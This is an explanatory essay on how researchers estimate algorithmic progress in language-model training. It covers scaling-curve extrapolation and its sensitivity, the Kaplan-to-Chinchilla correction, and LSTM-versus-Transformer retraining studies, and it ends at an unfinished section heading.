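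They also disagreed about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The critic pointed out that these models replace some training compute with run-time compute, so training compute no longer accounts for all the compute used to get a result. The analyst saw learning to reason as an improvement in method like any other, and thought the cost of running a model was usually too small to matter when assessing dangerous abilities. The critic thought it did matter for economically useful work.

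Two models from the Qwen series illustrate the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests with one-eleventh of the training compute, but it also produced about seven times as much text while answering them. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the whole reduction in training compute, because the two models were also close in ability before the post-training that taught the newer one to reason, although that comparison uses different tests.

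By the end of the exchange, both thought 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. The analyst's overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

### A forecast for September 2026

The two also made forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The critic predicted that a year later, the least training compute used by any model to reach a score of 65 would be around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less, with an 80% range from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The analyst predicted 1.9 × 10²³.

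The deadline has passed, but nobody can settle the forecasts as worded, because Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on it, compared with 73 on the old one. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, a listing that copies Artificial Analysis' data, later showed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9. The index changed again in June, August and September, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests. A score of 65 on the current index would require a far better model than the forecasters had in mind.

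One could still resolve the forecasts by requiring a model to be as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whatever its score on the original measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, could provide the comparison. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model 144 points on this index. Forecasters would then look for the model that reached at least 144 points by the deadline with the least training compute, provided that someone can estimate that compute.

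Small models have improved. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The gap between 32.9 and 52 is probably too large for changes in the index to explain.

A small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, like Qwen2.5-72B, its training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times the critic's central forecast. Since it scores so far above the target, a smaller model might be enough. A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the forecast. Resolving the forecast would require checking whether any model trained with about that much compute had matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp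 by the deadline.

### Why catching up can be faster than leading

Developers who are catching up can use a stronger model as a teacher, a technique called distillation, as the makers of DistilBERT did. This helps because the teacher's outputs can provide worked solutions and cleaner examples than ordinary text does. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* describes how the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp trained five specialist versions for areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model.

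The compute estimates in the December 2025 analysis generally cover only a model's own pre-training. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher and 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student that matches it, the analysis would show a 10-fold reduction in compute, even though the student could not have existed without the teacher. The teacher would probably have reduced the compute needed with an older recipe too, in which case part of the reduction did not come from the newer recipe.

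The analyst saw no reason to exclude distilled models, because developers can use existing models to build new ones. Including them is reasonable for predicting how quickly an ability will spread to developers with less compute, but not for judging what an older method could have achieved at the frontier.

Knowing that a result is possible also saves effort. The first developer may use compute on approaches that fail, and must commit to a huge training run without knowing whether it will work. Later developers often know roughly how the first one reached the result, and can design a model to just meet the known score with as little compute as possible. Their final training runs can therefore use less compute even if their general methods are no better.

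All this can make catch-up progress faster than frontier progress, but frontier progress can also be larger in compute terms, as the DQN example suggests. A catch-up rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the compute an old system would need. For example, even if developers in 2024 could match the best model of 2023 with a twentieth of the compute, developers in 2023 might not have been able to build the best model of 2024 with 20 times more.

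## Extrapolating an old system's scaling curve

To estimate how much compute an old method would need to reach a new result, researchers usually train small models with the old method and extrapolate the loss curve to sizes that would be too expensive to be worth training. The estimate therefore depends on an unmeasured part of the curve.

### From small runs to an estimate

The procedure has six steps:

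1. Train the old recipe at several small sizes and record how each model's loss falls as its training compute grows.
2. At each level of compute, keep only the run with the lowest loss.
3. Subtract the irreducible loss from these results. The remainder is the reducible loss.
4. Fit a power law to the reducible loss, meaning a formula of the form a·C^(−α), where C is compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls.
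5. Extend the line until it reaches the new system's reducible loss, and read off the compute at that point.
6. Divide by the compute that the new system used. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Models trained with either recipe have to predict the same text, split into tokens in the same way, because changing the text or the tokenization alters the loss by itself.

Gundlach and colleagues used this method to compare LSTMs and Transformers. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The extra training does no harm to the fit, because the run still passes through the point where it is the best use of its compute, which a run that stops too early never reaches. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted the curves to the best runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP and above. Their largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, so by the 6ND formula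 its training took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 65,000 times as much.

### How the gain changes with scale

Suppose the old recipe's reducible loss is a·C^(−α) and the new recipe's is b·C^(−β). If the new system trains with compute C, the old recipe matches it with the compute C_old for which

a·C_old^(−α) = b·C^(−β)

Solving for C_old gives (a/b)^(1/α)·C^(β/α), and dividing by C gives the gain:

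gain = (a/b)^(1/α)·C^(β/α − 1)

If the old and new recipes have equal exponents, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with compute if the new recipe has the larger exponent, because its line is steeper. If its exponent is smaller, the gain shrinks, and with enough compute the old recipe performs better.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the exponents. In a hypothetical example, the new recipe's exponent is 0.10, and researchers have measured the gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP but want to know it at 10²³ FLOP.

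| Old recipe's exponent | Growth in the gain when C is the new recipe's compute | Growth in the gain when C is the old recipe's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.09 | 4.6× | 4.0× |
| 0.08 | 32× | 16× |
| 0.07 | 370× | 63× |

If the measured gain was 5×, an exponent of 0.08 for the old system implies a gain of about 160× at the larger scale, while an exponent of 0.07 implies nearly 1,900×. Small runs may not be enough to distinguish these two cases. Over a hundredfold range of compute, curves with these exponents diverge by less than 5% of the reducible loss, and slightly worse tuning at one end of the range could easily produce a difference of that size.

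Errors in the height of the curve also matter, because converting loss into compute involves raising the reducible loss to the power 1/α, which is 12.5 when α is 0.08. If the extended curve is 5% too high, the compute estimate is about 1.8 times too large.

The table's middle column applies when researchers scale up the old recipe to match a new system trained with 10²³ FLOP, and the last column applies when they scale down the new recipe to match an old system trained with 10²³ FLOP. The gain is smaller in the last column because the old system reaches a higher loss with that budget, and the two curves are closer together at that loss.

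A published figure can change a lot depending on whether the compute budget is taken to be the old system's or the new one's. Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain as a function of the old recipe's compute. Their result for 2023 is a gain of about 1,300× from replacing the LSTM with an early-style Transformer, but their fitted curves reproduce it only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the Transformer's budget. If it is the LSTM's budget, the same curves give roughly 230×.

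They also tested how much their overall estimate of 3,360×, which includes some smaller improvements, depends on the exponents. They widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25%. The estimate ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value. It ranged from 17× to 2.16 million× when they changed only the exponent in the formula.

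The wider range exaggerates the uncertainty because it comes from changing only the exponent in a·C^(−α). The formula always equals a when C is 1, so changing the exponent rotates the line around its value at 1 FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the data, and the line no longer passes through the measurements. The narrower range is the fairer test, and its ends still differ by a factor of 74.

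Gundlach and colleagues chose the 25% as a scenario. Their statistical margins on the exponents were much smaller, at most ±0.001, but these reflect only how closely the runs fit a straight line. They do not account for the possibility that the line bends over the next five orders of magnitude, or that better tuning would have given a different line. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data to matter more than the fitting.

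### Errors in the irreducible loss

Researchers can't observe the irreducible loss directly, so they estimate it from how the loss curve flattens. Small runs have losses far above the level where the flattening becomes obvious.

In another invented example, an old recipe reaches a loss of 3.800 with 10¹⁷ FLOP and 3.184 with 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the true irreducible loss is 1.8. The table shows what three researchers conclude when they fit these two measurements but assume different irreducible losses.

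| Assumed irreducible loss | Fitted exponent | FLOP needed for a loss of 2.4 | FLOP needed for a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.075 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.8 | 0.080 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.9 | 0.085 | 6.4 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

For a loss of 2.4, the highest estimate is three times the lowest. For 2.2, it is 14 times the lowest, because the target is closer to the irreducible loss. These ranges would be wider if the researchers had not refitted the curve, since assuming a higher irreducible loss also makes the fitted line steeper, which offsets part of the error. Someone who combines a curve from one study with an irreducible loss from another doesn't get this offset, and an error of 0.1 in the irreducible loss then changes the estimate for a loss of 2.4 by a factor of 7 to 10.

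Published values differ by more than that. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates for Transformers that run from 1.68 to 2.01. Part of the spread reflects real differences between datasets, since some text is harder to predict, but two teams can also get different values from identical data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) uses two fits to the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues. The original fit has an irreducible loss of 1.69 and a reducible loss that falls with an exponent of 0.155. A re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, meant to correct small fitting errors, gives 1.82 and 0.178.

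At 10²¹ FLOP the two fits predict almost the same loss, 2.29 and 2.31. Their forecasts then separate:

| Target loss | FLOP needed, original fit | FLOP needed, re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.7 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 1.9 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.8 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | No amount is enough |

So whether the old recipe could ever match a system with a loss of 1.8 depends on which fit one believes.

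Gundlach and colleagues tried values from 1.6 to 2.2 for the irreducible loss and found their result much less sensitive to it than to the exponents. This makes sense because they use the same irreducible loss for both designs, and by their fits the Transformer would still be about 0.8 above it at the 2023 budget. The result would probably be more sensitive to the irreducible loss if the target were stronger.

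A scaling formula can fit its data very closely and still be much less accurate when extrapolated. *Skaling* (2026) tests several formulas inside and outside the range of the runs used to fit them. In one test, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has an R² of 0.995, meaning it accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the fitted data, yet its error far outside the range is about three times its error inside. A new formula proposed in the same paper nearly halves the error inside the range but does only slightly better far outside it, with an error of 2.32 against 2.46 for the old one.

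### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

Researchers have already made one expensive mistake by extending a curve from small runs. Kaplan and colleagues advised favouring model size over data, based on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.88, where C is training compute, or C^0.73 after adjusting for batch size. This result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

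Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5. For the compute budget of their model Chinchilla (5.88 × 10²³ FLOP), Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted formula gives an optimal size of roughly 820 billion parameters. Chinchilla has about 70 billion, and it outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing the original result and then changing one part of the set-up at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

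| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The decay schedule explained little. Matching it to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached an exponent of 0.5 without any decay.

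Kaplan and colleagues made a larger error by leaving the last layer out of their compute count. This layer turns the network's internal state into a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. Omitting it understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, the ideal training run would have ended before the warmup did. The small models had to train on extra text to finish the warmup, which left less compute for model size. The best model size therefore appeared too low at small budgets and appeared to grow too quickly as budgets increased.

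The last problem was with the optimizer settings. Every run processed about 524,000 tokens per training step, so a model trained on a small compute budget received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the number of tokens per step, the learning rate and another optimizer setting separately for each model size.

All three errors shrink as models grow, so they distorted mainly the small end of the line and changed its slope. An error that affected every size equally would only have moved the line up or down. The error in the slope matters more the further the line is extended. R² did not reveal the problem, since it was slightly higher for the misleading exponent than for the corrected one.

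Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. Then they counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, leaving out the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into numbers). A power law fitted to this artificial data had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the adjusted 0.73. Models that obeyed the later law exactly would therefore have seemed to support the earlier one. Five real models, none with more than 4.6 million parameters, gave similar results, with an exponent of 0.49 when Pearce and Song counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

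They also explain a difference in the loss curves that matters more directly for scaling up an old system. Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss with a power law that has no irreducible term and got an exponent of 0.057. This curve fits well over the sizes they tested, but extended far enough, it predicts a loss approaching zero, which no model can achieve. A researcher who used it for an old recipe would underestimate the compute needed to match a much better system, and would not notice if the old recipe could not match it at any scale.

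The cost of the mistaken split, 3.7× at the 2023 budget, grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' equation, which takes the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as the truth, gives these ratios:

| Training compute with the older split | Compute relative to the best split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 46× |

The last row is itself an extrapolation well beyond the runs the formula is based on. Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler approximation for large budgets, but at 10²³ FLOP it gives only about 3×, less than half the full equation's result. The approximation drops a term that looks small at that budget but has a large effect because the full equation raises the sum of the terms to the power 6.5.

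The experiments of Porian and colleagues also suggest that poorly tuned small runs make an old recipe seem more promising at large scale than it is. At low compute, a shorter warmup and better optimizer settings each reduced the loss by up to 0.5, but at higher compute they made little difference. If researchers skip this tuning on an old recipe, its small models do worse than they should, and the scaling curve looks too steep.

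Of the set-ups tested, only the one with the tuned optimizer had a loss curve that extrapolated well. In a check of that curve, a model with 901 million parameters, trained with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, had a loss of 2.943, which fell within the predicted trend. This is good evidence for the method over short distances, but the check used only about three times the largest compute budget in the main experiments. Estimates for historical systems often extend the curve by a factor of many thousands.

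### Growing the model, the data or both

Researchers can use extra compute to train a larger model, train on more text, or both, and an old recipe looks worse if they allow only one of these to grow. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.58. Lowering this by 0.3 takes about 14 times the compute if model size and data grow together, and 19 times if only the data grows. Lowering it by 0.5 takes about 200 times the compute in the first case and 15,000 times in the second. Extra text alone can't lower the loss by more than about 0.54, because it doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size.

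Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this issue with a new design called Attention Latent Feedback. In an ordinary Transformer, a layer processing one token cannot directly use what deeper layers computed for the previous token. The new design gives it access to those results. They added it to a model with 1.6 billion parameters, 61 million of them active per token, trained on 48 billion tokens. It lowered the loss from 2.058 to 2.033.

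To express this as compute, they trained the ordinary model on up to twice as much text and found that it needed 1.38 times as many tokens to match the new design. But the new design processes the text twice during the last quarter of training, which raises its total compute by a factor of 1.253. Dividing 1.38 by 1.253 leaves a compute advantage of 1.10×.

The matching point of about 66 billion tokens lies within the range Xiong and colleagues trained on, so they didn't need a long extrapolation. But 1.10× is a small advantage. Independently trained versions of the underlying model differed in loss by 0.011, which is nearly half of the improvement from the new design and equivalent to roughly 15% more training tokens. They reduced this noise by starting the new design from a partly trained copy of the ordinary model, but the ordinary models trained on more text were separate runs, so the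 noise still affects the figure of 1.38.

The 1.10× also holds only if the ordinary model stays the same size. Xiong and colleagues report that when size and data can both grow, spending the extra 25% of compute on a larger ordinary model gives comparable efficiency. They give no ratio for this comparison, and their other compute ratio, 1.07×, compares the new design with a competing feedback design. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 1× for a developer who has plenty of text and can choose any model size.

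The advantage at fixed size can still be useful, for example to a developer who has run out of fresh text or who needs a model that fits on a particular device. But to estimate what an old recipe could have achieved with a larger budget, researchers should increase model size and data together, unless they have reason to think its makers could not have increased one of them.

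## Retraining old language-model designs at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the Transformer to explain a mismatch between estimates of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier statistical study, estimated that training efficiency improved about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested important improvements from those years in small models, the combined gain was less than 10×. Published figures for improvements they did not test contributed a further factor of less than 10, so small experiments account for a total gain of less than 100×.

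### Four configurations

An LSTM carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, whereas a Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to access all earlier tokens directly.

The comparison has four configurations:

- The LSTM has a single layer and follows good practice from 2017, before the Transformer took over.
- The Retro Transformer is a Transformer with older versions of four parts.
- The Kaplan Transformer is the Retro Transformer with Kaplan's split between model size and data.
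- The Modern Transformer has the parts that are standard today.

Gundlach and colleagues trained only three of these. For the Kaplan Transformer, they took the Retro Transformer's results and calculated how much compute the older split would waste. The Retro and Modern Transformers differ as follows:

| Part | What it does | Retro Transformer | Modern Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms intermediate results within a layer | GeLU | SwiGLU |
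| Normalization | Keeps intermediate results in a steady range | Layer normalization, after each computation | RMSNorm, before each computation |
| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how much the network adjusts at each stage | Inverse square root decay | Cosine decay |

All the networks were tiny. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million, compared with 124 million for the smallest GPT-2. The networks learned from 128-token passages of web text, each about the length of a paragraph, so the experiments do not test how well either design uses long texts.

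Gundlach and colleagues gave each family of models the same amount of tuning. They tried a range of learning rates on at least four model sizes, fitted a curve relating the best rate to network width, and used it to set the rate for every size. They took most other settings from published work.

They also made choices that helped the LSTM. Developers in 2017 usually trained LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. Dropout is unnecessary with plenty of text, and turning it off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. One layer also worked better than two at the smallest and largest sizes they tried. These choices adapt the old setup to the new scale, but better LSTM settings may exist.

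### What single changes are worth

To value each improvement separately, Gundlach and colleagues changed one part of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes were worth less than 2×:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each computation instead of after | 1.87× |
| Replacing the SGD optimizer with AdamW | 1.67× |
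| Replacing layer normalization with RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Choosing the best of three learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05× |
| Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW | Negligible |

Newer activation functions and position encodings also brought small gains.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted 21.7× efficiency advantage for the Modern Transformer over the LSTM. The measured advantage was 7.9×, probably because some of the improvements overlap. For example, if two changes both make training more stable, the second has less left to fix once the first is in place.

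This is a problem for any estimate that multiplies gains from separate papers. Here the product was almost three times too large, even though one team had measured all the gains in a similar set-up. The 7.9× is approximate because it comes from the fitted curves, and comparing individual training runs gives 5.9×.

These tests may also understate the value of the changes. Gundlach and colleagues point out that several changes barely reduced the compute needed but made training more reliable. A large run could fail without such a change, even if a small network may train well enough. This fits the argument in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that newer recipes mainly made large training runs possible.

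### A gap that grows with compute

The LSTM's disadvantage against the Modern Transformer grew from 7.9× at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29× at 2.5. But the Retro and Modern Transformers had nearly parallel curves, so the advantage of the newer parts stayed about the same at every size tested. The choice between SGD and Adam also made little difference to the slope. The steeper slope therefore seems to come from the Transformer itself rather than later refinements. Since Gundlach and colleagues scaled the four newer parts together, one part's gain could still have grown while another's shrank.

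Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol's work on speech, which also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, but other teams found little difference in slope between architectures.

The fitted curves, extended to the compute budgets of 2017, give the Transformer an advantage of about 77×. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the same advantage at 20× to 50× from published results on translation. In one comparison, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 23 times as much. The ratio was 52× in another comparison, but the older system was an ensemble, and training several networks inflates the ratio. The earlier statistical study put the advantage at 60×. These figures are close enough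 to make the extrapolation to 2017 believable, although the 20× to 50× estimate comes from translation, which is a different task.

The extrapolation to 2023 goes much further and has no comparable check. For a Transformer budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM:

| Step | Gain | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Kaplan Transformer | 352× | 72% |
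| From Kaplan's split to the Chinchilla-optimal one | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The last column is in doublings because the gains multiply. A gain of 3,360× is about 11.7 doublings of efficiency, and the first two steps account for 10.3 of them, or 88%. The gains from both steps depend on scale, so they would have improved efficiency far less for someone training small models over the same years.

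The remaining 2.6× includes a 2× gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2× figure from other papers. The newer Transformer parts they tested account for only about 1.3×.

Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier 22,000×. They left out better tokenizers, which might multiply the total by 1.68, and better training data, which might multiply it by up to 3, because they considered both figures highly uncertain. Including both at full value would raise the total to about 17,000×.

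That would be close to the earlier estimate, but the agreement would not confirm either number. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the statistical method may overstate progress about tenfold. If he is right, the figure to explain is nearer 2,200×, and their total is already too high.

### Fast progress or none, depending on the reference system

Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical developer to show how much a measured rate of progress depends on the reference system. Each year, the developer trains a Modern Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, using the same recipe but about four times as much compute as the year before.

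Compared with an LSTM, the gain of these models grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Compared with a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain is 2× every year and does not grow at all. Working backwards from the 2023 total at 63% a year gives roughly these figures:

| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
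|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 180× | 2× |
| 2020 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 780× | 2× |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360× | 2× |

In this example, nobody discovers anything between 2017 and 2023, but someone who measured progress against an LSTM would still report that algorithms had become almost 19 times as efficient. The same models' effective compute would grow about 89,000-fold when measured against the LSTM and 4,800-fold when measured against the dense Transformer.

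Rapid past progress against an old reference system does not show that current methods are improving. A forecaster could keep measuring progress of 63% a year against the LSTM as long as budgets grew, even if researchers had stopped finding better methods.

The LSTM is also the wrong reference for many questions about older systems. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so it would not have had the LSTM's weaker slope when scaled up. By the figures above, a Transformer with older parts and Kaplan's split would need about 10 times as much compute as the newest design to match it at the 2023 budget, far less than 3,360 times. That factor of 10 covers most of the architectural difference between GPT-2 and the models of 2023, but it excludes gains from better text and tokenizers.

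The zero growth in the example depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts designs are worth 2× at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues instead estimate 7× to 11× and expect the largest benefits in very large models. The 7× comes from a published comparison of training speed. The 11× comes from dividing the training hours for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B by those for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model of similar ability. That ratio is weak evidence because the two models were also trained on different chips and differ in other parts of their recipes.

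Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might help more at larger scales. In that case, progress would not be zero when measured against a dense Transformer, but it could still be much slower than when measured against an LSTM.

### How the estimate changed between versions

The study's estimate of the total gain at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP has roughly halved, from 6,930× in the first version to 3,360× now. Epoch AI's essay on software progress quotes a gain of over 20,000× from the first version, but that figure is for 10²³ FLOP, so comparing it with the current total would wrongly suggest a sixfold reduction.

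The result is similar at the larger budget. Epoch AI's quotation is based on the first version's figure for 2025, which is 21,400×. The first version's compute trend implies a budget of about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP in that year, somewhat more than the round number in the essay. If the current total grows by 63% a year from 2023, it reaches about 8,900× in 2025, around 40% of the earlier figure.

| | First version | Current version |
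|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM | 11.2 million parameters | 20.5 million parameters |
| LSTM's disadvantage at a reducible loss of 3.4 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| LSTM's disadvantage at a reducible loss of 2.5 | 26× | 29× |
| Gain from the LSTM to the Kaplan Transformer, 2023 budget | 725× | 352× |
| Total gain, 2023 budget | 6,930× | 3,360× |

The gaps within the tested range changed little, and if anything they grew. Only the extrapolated gain from replacing the LSTM fell, while the other two factors stayed at 3.7× and 2.6×. The fitted slopes must therefore have changed, probably because the current version includes larger LSTMs, and a small change in slope was enough to halve the result.

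Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM has to be extrapolated even further. A 1,300× gain from replacing the LSTM with the Retro Transformer means that an LSTM would need 1,300 times the 2023 budget, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to match the Retro Transformer. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the LSTM's scaling trend has to hold for eight more orders of magnitude. At 20 tokens per parameter, an LSTM trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have about 380 billion parameters.

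An LSTM with 380 billion parameters would also have nearly all of them in the LSTM layer, unlike the LSTMs in the experiments. In the largest LSTM tested, about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters are in a table that stores a list of numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which leaves only 1.2 million for the layer. In the largest Transformer, more than half of the parameters are outside the table. The slope measured in the small models may therefore partly reflect the benefit of a larger table, and it could become steeper or shallower once most of the parameters are in the layer.

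Epoch AI raises another objection, which better scaling experiments would not resolve. AI systems had recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, and improvements that help only as compute grows cannot explain this. Its essay suggests that better data is the more likely cause. It still considers scale-dependence important to earlier progress, and Forethought also concludes that many past improvements in pre-training were scale-dependent.

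The evidence supports the direction of the result much better than its size. The LSTM fell further behind within the tested range, and the estimates for 2017 roughly agree with results from real systems. But nobody has trained an LSTM at anywhere near 2023 budgets, so it is unknown whether the gap at that scale is 300× or 3,000×.

### Improvements that help at any scale

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help only large models and have little effect on small ones or even make them worse.

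Layer normalization is one of their compute-independent examples. It rescales the values within each input to keep them in a steady range. When it was introduced in 2016, an LSTM that used it needed about 60% as many training steps as one without it, a gain of 1.67×. Developers still use it or close variants in much larger networks.

The researchers' compute-dependent examples include multi-query attention. In ordinary attention, several "heads" search the earlier tokens in parallel, and each head stores its own data about them. Multi-query attention lets the heads share one set of data, which saves a lot of memory when the model writes an answer. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, explains in a summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that this saving mattered little in the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew.

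To test the classification, the team trained small networks based on GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They ran each version for 50,000 steps and counted the steps it took to match the final loss of a baseline without the improvements. If a version never matched that loss, they used its own best loss as the target and counted the steps the baseline had taken to reach it.

| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
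|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation faster on a graphics processor. It shortened the larger model's training from 484 to 320 minutes, but it hardly affects the number of steps, so it shows almost no improvement on this measure. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

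The combined gain of about 3.5× shows that developers can make useful progress without much compute. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65×, which is close to the combined gain, so these improvements overlap much less than the larger set that Gundlach and colleagues combined.

But the same combination gave a gain of only 1.80× in the larger model. Sanderson and colleagues call layer normalization and rotary encoding compute-independent because they helped at both sizes, although the gains were clearly smaller in the larger model. A researcher who assumed the 3.5× gain would hold at every scale could therefore overestimate how much compute an old recipe would need.

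The evidence for the compute-dependent group is weaker. Multi-query and sparse attention went from harmful to roughly neutral, and neither made training more efficient. The main benefit of multi-query attention comes after training. In the original 2019 tests, it cut the time to produce each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds but left training speed almost unchanged. Multi-query attention became more useful as models grew, but that is little help in estimating how much training compute an older recipe would need.

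The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. If these losses are correct, both versions reached the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps, so their gains should be at least 1× by the study's own definition. The study reports gains of 0.93× and 0.96×.

Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements have supplied perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from better algorithms. He also cautions that the team classified improvements partly from the published literature instead of testing each one at many scales. Their experiments compare only two sizes, one about twice as large as the other, and 50,000 steps is less than a tenth of the training the full-size version normally needs. Gundlach and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes, so their comparison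 of the LSTM and the Transformer is stronger evidence that some gains grow with scale.

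## Estimating the counterfactual from models already released

Retraining experiments usually use small networks because researchers have to pay for every run. But developers have already trained models at every scale up to the frontier and published results for many of them. Researchers can record each released model's training compute, release date and performance, then estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from compute. They attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that growth in capital and labour does not explain.

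### A scaling law that includes the date

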